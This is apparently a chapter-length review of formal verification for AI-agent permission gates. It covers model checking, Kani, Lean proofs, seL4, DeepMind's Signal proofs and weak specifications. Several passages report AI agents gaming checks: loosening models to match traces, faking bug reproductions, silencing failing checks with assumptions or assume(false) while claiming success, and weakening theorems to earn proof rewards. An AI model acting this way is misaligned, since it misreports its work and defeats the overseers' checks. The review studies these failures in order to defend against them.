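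For assurance, a model that omits states the program can reach is worse than one that includes states it can't. Extra states tend to cause false alarms, which an engineer can recognise by failing to reproduce them in the real program. If the model omits something the program does, the checker can pass the model and miss a bug in the program.

These averages may not apply to a permission gate. *SysMoBench* (2026), a blog review of the benchmark, argues that five of the seven distributed systems are essentially variations on consensus or leader election. Nearly every language model did well on the simpler locks, which a small gate may resemble more closely. The scores also depend on the tools around the language model. In a later test on five other systems, Claude Code alone, running Opus 4.8, scored 70% on conformance. Specula scored 100% with the same language model because it repeatedly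 compares its models with the code and repairs them.

### Tying the model to the code

Specula makes this comparison by *trace validation*. It adds logging to the real program, runs it, and uses TLC to check whether the model can follow each recorded step. A mismatch shows exactly where the model and the code differ. The check covers only what happened in the recorded runs. In one run that SIGOPS describes, the program never used a certain lock operation, so the recordings provided no evidence about it.

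An AI agent told to make the traces match can also cheat by loosening the model until it allows almost anything. For instance, a model that lets a server vote for any candidate can replay any recorded election. Specula therefore also checks each repaired model against the protocol's invariants, which an overly permissive model is likely to break. Konnov (2026) describes testing that the model can take each step the program takes and that the program can take each step the model takes.

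*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) responds to a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had asked Claude to formalise the company's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and obtained 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that finding them does not establish that the remaining code is correct. For claims about code, they prefer a mechanical translator based on a precise definition of the programming language. Correcting a mistake in one of its rules fixes the translation of every program that uses the rule, whereas a language model may make a different mistake each time. For any model that can run, they also suggest the comparison testing that Cedar's developers use, which takes less work.

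Specula found 249 bugs in 48 systems and reproduced them in the real code, and developers have confirmed 68 of the 89 that the team reported. Reproducing a bug shows that it is real even if the model that led to it was poor, but a pass has no such independent check. Cheng and colleagues say that they cannot formally guarantee that their agents model everything relevant. Reproduction also needs some supervision, because when the team ran Specula with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, it faked six reproductions by injecting illegal states into the running program.

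### Checking the code itself

Kani, an open-source tool from AWS for programs written in Rust, needs no handwritten model because it translates the compiler's own intermediate version of the program. Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Kani*, explain how it works. The engineer writes a harness much like a property-based test, except that each input is an unknown that stands for every value of its type. Kani then uses *bounded model checking*:

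1. Replace each loop with k copies of its body.
2. After the last copy, add an *unwinding assertion*, which fails if the loop would need another pass.
3. Turn the resulting program into equations that relate each variable to earlier ones.
4. Ask a logic solver whether any values satisfy

equations ∧ (¬check₁ ∨ ¬check₂ ∨ …)

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not". The checks include the unwinding assertions. Any solution is a counterexample, a set of inputs that makes at least one check fail. If there is no solution, every check holds, including those that say k passes were enough. The result is then complete for all the inputs that the harness allows, even though the method is called bounded.

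The shop's gate loops through its rules. With k = 4, a policy with five rules makes the unwinding assertion fail, so Kani does not report a pass. The engineer can increase k or add an assumption to the harness that policies have at most four rules. With the assumption, a pass is complete for policies of up to four rules. An auditor should therefore read the harness as well as the verdict. Delmas and colleagues warn that an assumption no input can satisfy makes every check pass.

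Sometimes a complete bound exists, but checking up to it takes too long. Firecracker, which AWS uses to run virtual machines, calculates greatest common divisors as part of limiting each machine's traffic. For 64-bit numbers the loop needs at most 93 passes, so a bound of 94 is enough, but Kani did not finish within an hour. Delmas and colleagues then gave Kani a condition that every pass of the loop preserves, so it no longer had to unroll the loop, and the check took 0.54 seconds. The solver could not prove that the result divides both inputs, which is the natural property to check, so they settled for proving that the result is positive, which is much weaker.

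Kani is good at finding faults at boundaries, where random testing is weak. In s2n-quic, Amazon's implementation of a network protocol, a fuzzer ran one function 16.8 million times without a failure. In 20 seconds, Kani found a check that fails near the size at which a number needs two bytes instead of one. Kani also found a bug in Cedar's policy engine that comparison testing against the Lean model had missed. The bug could crash a helper function when it searched for a multi-byte character.

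But Kani assumes that the program does one thing at a time, with no threads or asynchronous code. It could check that the gate's decision function denies any request that a forbid rule matches, but finding the revocation race would still require a model such as the one in TLA+.

### Kani on the Rust standard library

Nearly every Rust program relies on the language's standard library, so a gate written in Rust inherits the library's faults. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) describes a public campaign to check it. Volunteers and researchers wrote 725 Kani harnesses by hand in sixteen months, but the library has 33,955 functions. AWS then built a tool that writes harnesses automatically. It skipped 17,207 functions, more than half of them because they are generic (they work on many types of data). Of the 16,748 functions that got a harness, 11,970 passed,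 which is about 35% of the library. The other 4,778 failed because of timeouts, unsupported features or missing models of outside code.

The checks were for *undefined behavior*, operations after which the language does not define what the program will do. They covered access outside a block of memory, invalid pointers, uninitialised memory and arithmetic overflow in unsafe code, but not data races or violations of Rust's rules on when two pointers may refer to the same data. Most harnesses did not check whether the function returned the right answer, so a sorting function that left its list unsorted could have passed. Only 989 functions, counting both automatic and handwritten harnesses, passed against a written contract stating what the function requires and guarantees.

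Some of the passes are hard to interpret. Programmers mark a Rust function "unsafe" when callers must meet conditions that the compiler cannot check. Yet 622 such functions passed Kani's checks on all inputs with no conditions stated. Cook and colleagues explain that a person has to determine whether each function is harmless as far as Kani's checks go or misbehaves in a way that Kani does not check.

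The campaign found incorrect documentation and a few other mistakes, but no new memory-safety vulnerabilities. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026) calls this a quiet endorsement of the library's existing tests. That seems reasonable for the functions that passed. The result is less reassuring about the rest, since developers had reported more than 74 soundness bugs in the library over three years, and the campaign has barely covered concurrent code, where nobody has yet solved its two challenges.

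### Models learned from an agent's behavior

Nobody can write down exactly what a language model will do next, so in *AgentGuard*, Koohestani proposes building a model of an agent's behavior by observing it. A developer lists the agent's possible states and actions. AgentGuard counts how often each action leads from one state to another and uses the counts to build a *Markov decision process*, in which every action has a fixed probability of leading to each next state. A probabilistic model checker called Storm then calculates quantities such as the maximum probability of reaching a given state.

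Koohestani demonstrates the idea on RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs. AgentGuard might learn, for example, that after forming a hypothesis the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. Storm can use such figures to estimate the chance of a successful fix and the number of cycles it will take. A very high number suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop, so a developer could have the system stop the agent.

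Storm's calculation can be exact, but its input probabilities are estimates. Suppose the shop's agent has been in the state "refund refused" 400 times and has never responded by calling the payment system directly. A model built from these counts gives this bypass a probability of zero. By the 3/n rule, 400 refusals without a bypass are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.75%, if they are independent. If a long task included 20 refusals, each with a 0.75% chance of a bypass, the agent would bypass the gate in about 14% of such tasks. Koohestani acknowledges that runtime verification cannot prove anything about unobserved paths.

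The choice of states also matters. If "reading email" covers both ordinary messages and messages with hidden instructions from an attacker, the learned probabilities average over the two and mostly reflect the ordinary ones. AgentGuard keeps updating its counts as the agent's behavior changes, but only after the new behavior has occurred.

Other projects address parts of this problem. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes ProbGuard, which also learns a model from recorded runs but applies statistical bounds that account for limited data. Such bounds normally assume that future runs will resemble the recorded ones. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that calculates an upper limit on the probability of a policy violation, and this limit holds however failures are correlated. Suppose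 two detectors of private data each miss 5% of cases. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.25% of cases, but if they miss the same cases, both miss 5%. The method still needs each detector's miss rate, which someone has to measure on data that resembles real use.

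## What a machine-checked proof shows

Even if a model checker finds no errors in the shop's gate with three agents and four rules, the gate could still fail with a fifth rule. A proof can cover every case at once because it reasons about an arbitrary policy instead of trying policies one by one.

### The gate as a theorem

Work in a proof assistant begins with definitions of a rule, an answer and a gate. A simple gate takes a few lines of Lean, slightly abbreviated here. `P` is the policy, `q` is the request, `any` searches a list, `!` means "not" and `&&` means "and".

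```lean
inductive Answer | allow | deny

structure Rule where
  isPermit : Bool
  applies  : Request → Bool

def gate (P : List Rule) (q : Request) : Answer :=
  if P.any (fun r => !r.isPermit && r.applies q) then deny
  else if P.any (fun r => r.isPermit && r.applies q) then allow
  else deny

theorem default_deny (P : List Rule) (q : Request) :
    gate P q = allow → ∃ r ∈ P, r.isPermit ∧ r.applies q
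```

The theorem is the first of the shop's two requirements, where `∃ r ∈ P` means "there is a rule `r` in `P`".

The proof follows the code. If the gate returned "allow", it must have taken the middle branch, because the first and last branches return "deny". It takes the middle branch only when a search of the list finds a permit rule that applies, and the theorem states that such a rule exists. The proof also relies on the fact that if `any` returns true, the list contains an element that passes the test. Lean's library proves this by *induction*. The fact holds for the empty list, and if it holds for a list, it also holds for that list with one more element. Those two steps cover lists of every length, so a finite proof can cover infinitely many policies.

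"For every input" therefore means every list of rules, including the empty one, and every value of type `Request`. It does not cover raw text that a parser has not yet turned into a request, or anything the definitions omit. This gate has no clock or memory, so the theorem does not cover the case where a manager revokes a permission between the check and the refund.

Engineers rarely write out a whole proof. They give Lean short commands called *tactics*, which build the full proof as one long expression, and the kernel checks that this expression proves the theorem. A bug in a tactic or a language model's mistake can waste time, but if the kernel is sound, it will reject an invalid proof. A proof may use *axioms*, statements that the kernel accepts without proof. Ordinary Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms, including a version of the axiom of choice.

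### Five premises

Suppose a vendor tells the shop that its gate is "formally verified", and the shop concludes that its agent will do only what a rule permits. That conclusion depends on five premises.

1. *The theorem captures what people meant.* The theorem above would still hold if `applies` matched the wrong orders.
2. *The theorem is about the program that runs.* Cedar's theorems are about a model in Lean, and its customers run a program in Rust.
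3. *The checker is sound.* A kernel with a bug might accept a false theorem.
4. *The rest of the trusted base behaves as assumed.* The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean, but that nobody has proved. It usually includes a compiler, an operating system and a processor.
5. *Every relevant action passes through the component.* An agent with a second route to the payment system can ignore a perfect gate.

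The kernel checks only that the proof establishes the theorem, which is usually more certain than any of these five facts.

Engineers can have the kernel check part of the second premise by proving a bigger theorem that links the model to the compiled program. They then have to define what each machine instruction does, and that definition becomes part of the trusted base. The fifth premise can shrink in a similar way if the theorem covers more of the system. In both cases some assumption remains, though it may be a better one. A presentation by Lean (2026) gives a small example, SampCert, which AWS uses to add random noise to statistics so that they don't reveal individuals' data. A custom tool extracts the running code from the Lean development, so the trusted base includes that tool but not Lean's compiler.

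Faulty specifications and unverified parts of the surrounding system often cause problems in practice. The assumption that the checker is sound is easier to examine, because most of the ways a checker can fail leave a record an auditor can inspect.

### Placeholders, axioms and shortcuts

Every major proof assistant lets its users leave gaps while they work. In Lean and Isabelle, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and the tool continues as if the proof were there. Lean gives a warning, which is easy to miss in a long build log. A new axiom is a subtler gap. If an engineer declares as an axiom that no forbid rule ever applies, the kernel will accept whatever follows from it, and if the axioms contradict each other, the kernel will accept a proof of any statement.

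AI agents have found these gaps. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) cites an industrial report of a coding agent that silenced failing checks with an assumption and still reported success. In another project, a model learned to pass a verifier by writing `assume(false)`, after which the verifier accepts any claim. The checkers worked correctly in both cases, because the claims they accepted did follow from the assumptions.

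Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and a placeholder for a missing proof appears in that list as `sorryAx`. An auditor should ask for this list before reading anything else about the proof. The appendix to *PerMIT* (2026), which protects the long-term memory of AI agents against tampering, is a good model. It names the Lean version, confirms that the main theorems do not depend on `sorryAx`, and separates the guarantee for a single user, which Lean has checked, from results that exist only on paper or that nobody has formalised, such as the probability bounds.

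*PerMIT* also reports in its appendix that some executable checks rely on Lean's evaluator as well as the kernel. Such shortcuts are common because the kernel is slow at heavy calculation. Lean's `native_decide` command, for instance, compiles a calculation, runs it and accepts the answer as an axiom, so the compiler must be trusted too. A Lean file can also run programs while Lean is reading it, and such a program can add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel. A separate tool, lean4checker, detects this by replaying the stored proofs through the kernel.

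### Bugs in kernels and verifiers

The kernels that check proofs can also have bugs. Sozeau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that developers had found about one critical bug a year in Rocq, then called Coq. Sozeau's team responded by writing a checker for most of Rocq's logic and proving it correct in Rocq itself. They had to assume a property that implies the logic is consistent, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Lean's developers have also fixed soundness bugs in their kernel.

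The practical remedy is to check the proof again with a different program. Carneiro's Lean4Lean, a second checker for Lean written in Lean, can recheck all of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the original checker. Two independently written checkers could reflect the same misunderstanding of the logic, but they are unlikely to contain the same coding error. Rechecking a proof takes little work compared with finding it, so a vendor has no good reason to refuse.

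Many tools that vendors call verifiers have no small kernel. Dafny, VerCors and Verus take a program with notes on what each part should do, turn it into logical formulas, and pass these to an automatic solver such as z3. The translator and the solver are both large programs that change quickly, and z3 alone has had dozens of soundness bugs, according to Philipp.

Fuzzing finds some of the faults in program verifiers. Nauta, Gerhold and Huisman (2026), in *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers*, ran VerCors on a stream of generated programs and reported several crashes, one of which affected C++ programs in which a name consisted entirely of the letters u and l. They also found three issues in VeriFast, two of them new, and none in Dafny. They looked for crashes and deliberately left out unsoundness, which, unlike a crash, can lead someone to believe a false theorem. Testing for soundness requires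 programs for which the right verdict is already known. The paper cites an earlier fuzzer, XDsmith, that generates such programs for Dafny.

When the person writing the proof is honest, a soundness bug in the proof checker is unlikely to do much harm. The bug would have to affect a proof that somebody wrote, and the theorem would also have to be false. Once the developers fix the bug, old proofs can be rechecked with the new version. The danger is greater when an AI agent writes the proof and is rewarded when it passes. Philipp argues that such an agent has every reason to look for soundness bugs, just as an attacker looks for the one input that a gate mishandles.

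### Making solvers justify their answers

Philipp's own project tries to remove solvers from the trusted base. A solver that finds a solution to a set of conditions can output it for anyone to test. But a verifier passes a program only when the solver reports that no solution exists, which leaves nothing to test. To make that result checkable, the solver can write a *certificate*, a list of steps that a much simpler program can follow.

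Take two unknowns, x and y, each either true or false, and four conditions:

1. x is true or y is true.
2. x is true or y is false.
3. x is false or y is true.
4. x is false or y is false.

No values of x and y meet all the conditions, and the certificate proves this in two steps. If x were false, condition 1 would make y true and condition 2 would fail, so x must be true. But then condition 3 makes y true and condition 4 fails. Each step lists the conditions it uses, so the checker never has to search and can be small enough for engineers to prove it correct.

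In Philipp's system, AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and a person reviewed only the specifications. For most kinds of certificate, the agents built two checkers, one in Isabelle and a faster one in Rust. The verifier Verus needed 3,726 answers from z3 to verify the programs in 20 Rust packages, and the checkers certified all of them. Philipp also found soundness defects in five solvers, including z3, and in three existing proof checkers, so wrong answers are a practical concern.

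When the system was attacked with planted defects, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the surrounding tools, which enforce the rules that the agents work under, let attacks through in six places until Philipp fixed them. In an earlier mutation test, one checker still passed verification after two exit calls were swapped, even though it then printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. The theorem covered the checker's decision but not the choice of which message to print, so Philipp extended the proof to include that choice. The few lines that do the printing remain on a published list of everything still trusted, which Philipp calls a *trust manifest*.

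### seL4 and the cost of proof

The best-known proof about a working system is for seL4, an operating-system kernel. Such a kernel is the core program that divides a computer's memory and processor time among other programs, and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. seL4 isolates the programs that run on it from each other, which a sandbox also has to do.

According to Donaldson, the original seL4 proof covered 8,700 lines of C. Proving that the code does only what its specification allows took about 165,000 lines of Isabelle, or 19 for every line of code. The team estimated the effort at about 20 person-years, including building the tools it needed. When the team later added a new way for programs to reply to messages, updating the proofs took about another person-year. Donaldson also cites a study of seL4 and other large proofs which suggests that the length of a proof grows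 with the square of the length of its statement, so a requirement twice as long would need about four times as much proof.

The seL4 project has always published its assumptions with its theorems. In 2009 it assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written assembly code were correct. seL4 now lists proofs for Arm, RISC-V and Intel processors. For some of these, the proofs extend to the compiled program, so they no longer assume that the compiler is correct. The company Proofcraft has completed the proof for 64-bit Arm chips that one program cannot learn another's information without authorisation. This proof does not cover leaks through timing, and seL4's announcement of it links to the assumptions. An engineer who wants to build a sandbox on seL4 can check which of the listed assumptions fail on the machine in question.

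AI agents have changed how much work it takes to write proofs, but they haven't made the proofs shorter. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes how agents wrote Rocq proofs for parts of a widely used compression library in 1,595 sessions over 70 days, with people approving every change to a specification. The proof for one function, `lzma_decode`, is 183,268 lines long, more than the whole of the original seL4 proof, but it establishes only that the function uses memory safely under stated conditions. Buyers can therefore learn very little from a proof's length.

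### AlphaProof Code and Signal

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a much larger result by AI agents. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs of security properties for `libsignal`, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. The proofs apply to the compiled machine code. The paper describes them as the first to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol implementation.

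People and language models first translated Signal's security goals into Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification. Another Lean file defined what each instruction of a 64-bit Arm processor does. Prover agents running on Google's Gemini then searched for proofs, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. Agents then audited the result and marked the parts that needed a second look from a person. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes DeepMind as saying these parts made up just one percent of the codebase.

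The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. If the kernel is sound, nobody has to read them, because the kernel has already checked every line. People do need to read the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that the proof depends on. If those lines define even one instruction wrongly, the theorems describe a processor that differs from the real one.

The code was also far bigger than anything in the original seL4 proof. Antipov (2026), in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*, reports that it was 560 kilobytes, or 140,000 machine instructions, and that five specialists directed the agents. The project took four weeks, so it used about 20 person-weeks, against 20 person-years for seL4. This comparison favors the agents because it leaves out the work of building AlphaProof Code and the computing cost.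 DeepMind has not published that cost, but Google describes the method as computationally demanding.

The verification of Signal's encryption code involved ten theorems, according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, a report by the news site VPNLab. They cover the handshake in which two people's devices first agree on a key, and the *Triple Ratchet*, which keeps replacing that key during the conversation. The verified properties include *forward secrecy*, which keeps old messages secret if someone steals a key later, and *post-compromise security*, which restores secrecy after a temporary break-in.

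The theorems are of two kinds. *Symbolic* proofs assume that nobody can break the encryption without the key. *Computational* proofs are closer to reality, because they treat the attacker as a program with limited computing power and bound its chance of success. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the computational results hold against attackers with ordinary computers. The only proof that covers a future quantum computer is a symbolic proof of the handshake's secrecy. A buyer who read "post-quantum" and "formally verified" in the same paragraph could easily think that more had been proved about quantum attacks than actually has been.

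To test the method, the researchers put two long-fixed bugs back into copies of the program. Antipov reports that one made the program save an unsafe session state and the other broke the check of a public key when two devices reconnected. For each bug, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the program violated a security theorem. This is stronger evidence of a fault than a failure to prove the theorem, which might only mean that the agents gave up too soon. It is also some evidence for the first premise, because a specification too weak to matter would probably have held for the faulty programs too. However, the sample was only two bugs, and the researchers already knew about both.

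The work found no new flaw in the Signal code it covered, but it found 15 gaps and errors in an earlier published analysis of the Double Ratchet, a forerunner of the Triple Ratchet. Experts had read that analysis without a kernel to check each step, so the gaps and errors are a fair measure of what such a check adds.

The result has precise limits:

- It applies to version 0.105.4 of `libsignal`, compiled for 64-bit Arm Linux and linked into a small command-line program built for the purpose. It covers neither the whole library nor the phone apps.
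- It covers conversations between two people, so it leaves out group chats and the use of one account on several devices.
- It leaves out the generation of keys and leaks through side channels such as timing or power use.
- It assumes that the underlying cryptographic building blocks are secure.

VPNLab reports that the researchers expect the theorems to hold for the phone apps if the apps run the protocol code unchanged. That condition is the second premise again, and for the apps it remains an expectation. The news site 9to5Mac went further with the headline "Google DeepMind analysis proves Signal and WhatsApp encryption is secure". The proof did not cover WhatsApp's software, and Antipov mentions independent research from 2026 that found differences between `libsignal` and the version in WhatsApp Web.

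Even for Signal's own code, an attacker can avoid the part that the theorems cover. Antipov describes a known attack in which someone links an extra device to a victim's protected chat and can then read the messages without breaking any encryption.

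## When the specification says less than was meant

Before anyone proves a theorem, someone has to turn a requirement in English into a formal statement, and whether the theorem is the one the shop needed depends on that step. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) lists common mistakes in this translation, such as dropping an assumption, choosing the wrong kind of number, or writing conditions that nothing can meet. The kernel still accepts correct proofs of the resulting theorems, because it checks the proof only against the formal statement.

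### Faults in a gate's specification

The shop would notice within minutes if a gate met both requirements by denying everything, but other weak specifications are harder to spot. *IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, describes a mistake many newcomers make when specifying a sorting program. They require the output to be in ascending order but forget to require that it contain the same items as the input, so a program that always returns an empty list passes verification.

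Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, give an exact definition. For each input x that the specification covers, let A(x) be the set of outputs it accepts. The specification is *strong* if A(x) always has exactly one member, and *weak* if it sometimes has more. The shop's requirements are weak because when a permit rule matches and no forbid rule does, they accept both "allow" and "deny". A third requirement fixes this:

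3. If some permit rule matches a request and no forbid rule does, the gate allows it.

Now every policy and request has exactly one acceptable answer. Weakness in this sense is sometimes acceptable, since a logger might be free to record two simultaneous events in either order. A strong specification can still be wrong, because the single answer it accepts may be incorrect.

Weak specifications also occur in serious systems. The code of IronFleet, a verified distributed system, ensured that each request took effect exactly once, but its specification did not require this. Silva and colleagues describe how researchers disabled the code that discards duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification. With a similar omission in its specification, the shop could pay the same refund twice.

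A second kind of fault is an assumption that rules out nearly everything. Suppose an engineer wants the theorems to cover only policies in which no two rules share a name, and writes the condition as

for all rules r and s in P: name(r) ≠ name(s)

This leaves out the words "if r and s are different rules". When r and s are the same rule, the condition becomes name(r) ≠ name(r), which is never true, so only a policy with no rules meets it. Under this assumption, a gate that allowed every request whenever the policy had at least one rule would satisfy all three requirements. A common safeguard is to check that at least one input meets the assumptions, but the empty policy is enough to pass that check. An auditor should ask for a realistic example that meets the assumptions, such as the shop's own policy.

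Goldweber and colleagues cite a case from January 2022, when Notional Finance found that a verified program it had already deployed let attackers spend the same money twice. Part of the specification was *vacuous*, meaning that it held whatever the program did, and manual inspection had missed this.

A specification can also leave out a whole subject. The theorems about the gate cover its answers but don't limit the time or memory it uses. Suppose a rule uses a text pattern that takes twice as many steps to check with each added character in the request. A request of 40 characters would then take about a trillion steps, or 18 minutes at a billion steps a second. If the shop's software times out after ten seconds and lets the refund through, the gate has still met its specification.

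Finally, a formula can mean something different in the proof assistant from what it means in ordinary mathematics. In Lean, as Feng explains in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (2026), subtracting a natural number from a smaller one gives 0. An engineer might define a refund as within budget when

limit − total refunded ≥ 0

With a limit of $500 and refunds of $800, Lean computes 500 − 800 as 0, so the condition holds, as it does for every other total.

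A specification can also be too strong, for example by requiring a sorting program to return its input unchanged. Trying to prove that a program meets it wastes an engineer's time, but the proof fails, so nobody gains false confidence.

### A false claim that Lean can prove

Translating ordinary language into formal statements is called *autoformalisation*, and AI systems now do much of it. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, show how a translator can turn a false claim into a true theorem. They began with a correct step of reasoning:

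3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 45

This is right because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. Here x is about 1.46. They then changed 45 to 51, which makes the step false, and gave it to Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. Kimina declared x to be a natural number, which gives this theorem:

for every natural number x: 3ˣ = 5 ⇒ 3ˣ⁺² = 51

The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and none of them is 5. No x meets the condition, so there is no counterexample and the theorem is true. It would also be true with any other number in place of 51. When the step had the correct value of 45, Kimina had made x a real number, as it should have.

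Cornish and colleagues call this *silent correction*, and their benchmark measures it without anyone reading the translations. They took 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had marked error-free, and had a language model write a false version of each. Eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean, and another AI system tried to prove or refute the results. If it proves the translation of a false step, the translator has almost certainly changed the meaning. The method relies on the altered steps being false, and a panel of AI judges found that 97.8% were.

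All four systems trained specially for translation often corrected errors silently. Goedel, the best of the four at translating correct steps, did this most on the three harder sets of problems. The four general-purpose models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did this much less often. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training on correct Lean proofs causes this by teaching models that a good translation is one that can be proved.

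A translator can have a low score for silent correction and still be unfaithful. For example, one that turned every true step into "0 = 0" and every false step into "0 = 1" would get a perfect score on this benchmark while discarding all the content.

When a program contains a bug, a specification faithful to its requirements should make verification fail. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models written requirements and incorrect C programs. Stronger models wrote more specifications that the verification tool could process, and more that led to failed proofs, but these gains did not translate directly into specifications that matched the requirements.

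### Rewards for finished proofs

An AI agent rewarded for each finished proof can earn the reward by proving the intended theorem or an easier one. Suppose its gate wrongly stops at the first matching rule, so a permit listed before a forbid overrides it. Requirement 2 is false for this gate. The agent could repair the code, or it could add the assumption that no permit rule matches the request. With that assumption, the first matching rule can only be a forbid, so the proof succeeds, but the theorem no longer covers the cases in which the bug matters.

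If weaker specifications earn rewards more often, training will favour them, even if the model has no intention to deceive. *claimcheck* (2026) describes a countermeasure in AlphaVerus, a system that generates verified code. For each new specification, AlphaVerus tries to write a trivial program, such as one that denies everything, that satisfies it. If it succeeds, the specification is too weak to reward.

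It is less clear that current models exploit this gap when they are not being trained to finish proofs. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for such behaviour in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems. They had the same model write both the formal statement and the proof in one condition, and separated the two jobs in the other. Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled, and *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* reports no evidence of systematic gaming when one model did both jobs. This is some reassurance about those two models, but the experiment did not train them on the task, so it is weak evidence about how models would behave if training rewarded them for finished proofs.

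A simple precaution is to finalize the theorem before the agent starts and prevent the agent from editing it. Google DeepMind did this for Signal by having the system accept only proofs of specifications that experts had approved. The precaution doesn't help if an AI system wrote the original specification and nobody read it closely.

### How often AI translations are faithful

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to translate 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two AI judges from different companies accepted it. On a random sample, the result of this test matched the majority verdict of human reviewers 91.5% of the time.

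| System | Compiles | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with compiler feedback | 89.4% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.2 with feedback, search and a drafting tool | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

For the last two rows, GPT-5.2 was the only judge.

Compiler feedback raised the number of faithful translations from 45 to 127, and the number that compiled but failed the judges' test from 9 to 76. An agent that keeps revising until the error messages stop will often reach a statement that compiles but doesn't mean what the original meant. The agent with three tools produced 67 translations that compiled but that the judges rejected. Human reviewers checked all 67 and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

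The two newer models are much better, and most of their apparent errors are probably mistakes by the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the two models' 54 rejected translations and found real errors in only 4. That review had missed about one error in six when Zhang and colleagues compared it with human labels, and Opus was partly reviewing its own work. Still, the result is plausible, because a larger share of a judge's rejections are mistaken when real errors are rare. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of translations are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are real errors. If only 1% are unfaithful, 8% are. As AI systems get better at writing specifications, people who check the rejections will find that most are mistaken, and may stop checking.

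Nobody reviewed the newer models' translations that the judge accepted, so the models' overall error rate is unknown. These models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

Mathematical statements are only a rough guide to software. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) used 581 tasks from Codeforces, a programming contest site. For each task, an AI agent had to write two formal conditions, one defining valid inputs and one defining correct outputs. The researchers made the conditions executable and ran them on the site's official tests and on "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. A specification passed only if it accepted every valid example and rejected every invalid one.

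Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 77.8% of tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Codex would have passed on 76.6% if the tests had included only examples that a specification should accept. So on nearly a fifth of the tasks, Codex wrote conditions that accepted everything they should but also something they shouldn't. This is the dangerous kind of error for a gate, because it can let through something the gate should block. Understanding the problems was not the main difficulty, since Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of the 187 tasks for which it had written a wrong specification.

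The study also tested Codex as a judge of its own specifications. It approved 49 of the 191 that had failed a test, or about a quarter. A different model might do better, since Codex was likely to repeat its own misreadings, but a vendor that has one model both write and check a specification is using the same setup as the study.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) comes closer to everyday software, with specifications for fixing reported problems in real programs. Its judges found that 1,002 of 1,997 specifications (50.2%) failed at least one of five quality checks. Nearly all of these failed the check for faithfulness to the reported problem, and 56% of them failed only that check.

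### Testing a specification

The usual safeguard is to have people read the specification, which is normally far shorter than the proof. This review is necessary because only people know what they meant, but reviewers can disagree or miss weaknesses. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of human reviewers agreed on only 70% to 75% of 69 translations that a judge had rejected. Silva and colleagues checked 218 specifications that people had labelled strong or weak, and found 20 labels wrong. In 19 of those cases, people had labelled a weak specification strong. Perhaps a reader who knows what a program should do fills in a missing requirement without noticing that it is missing.

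Engineers can also plant faults in the code and see whether the proof still passes. This is mutation testing with the specification in place of the tests. Suppose someone deletes the line of the shop's gate that checks forbid rules. The default-deny theorem still holds, because the gate still allows only what some rule permits. This theorem therefore doesn't ensure that the gate enforces forbid rules, and the shop needs the second theorem as well.

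Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, tried this on 794 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. They examined 284 surviving faults by hand and found five weak specifications. The yield was low partly because some changes don't affect what a program does, so they survive however good the specification is. The method also suits automatic verifiers better than Lean, where changing the code's structure may break a handwritten proof even though the theorem is still true.

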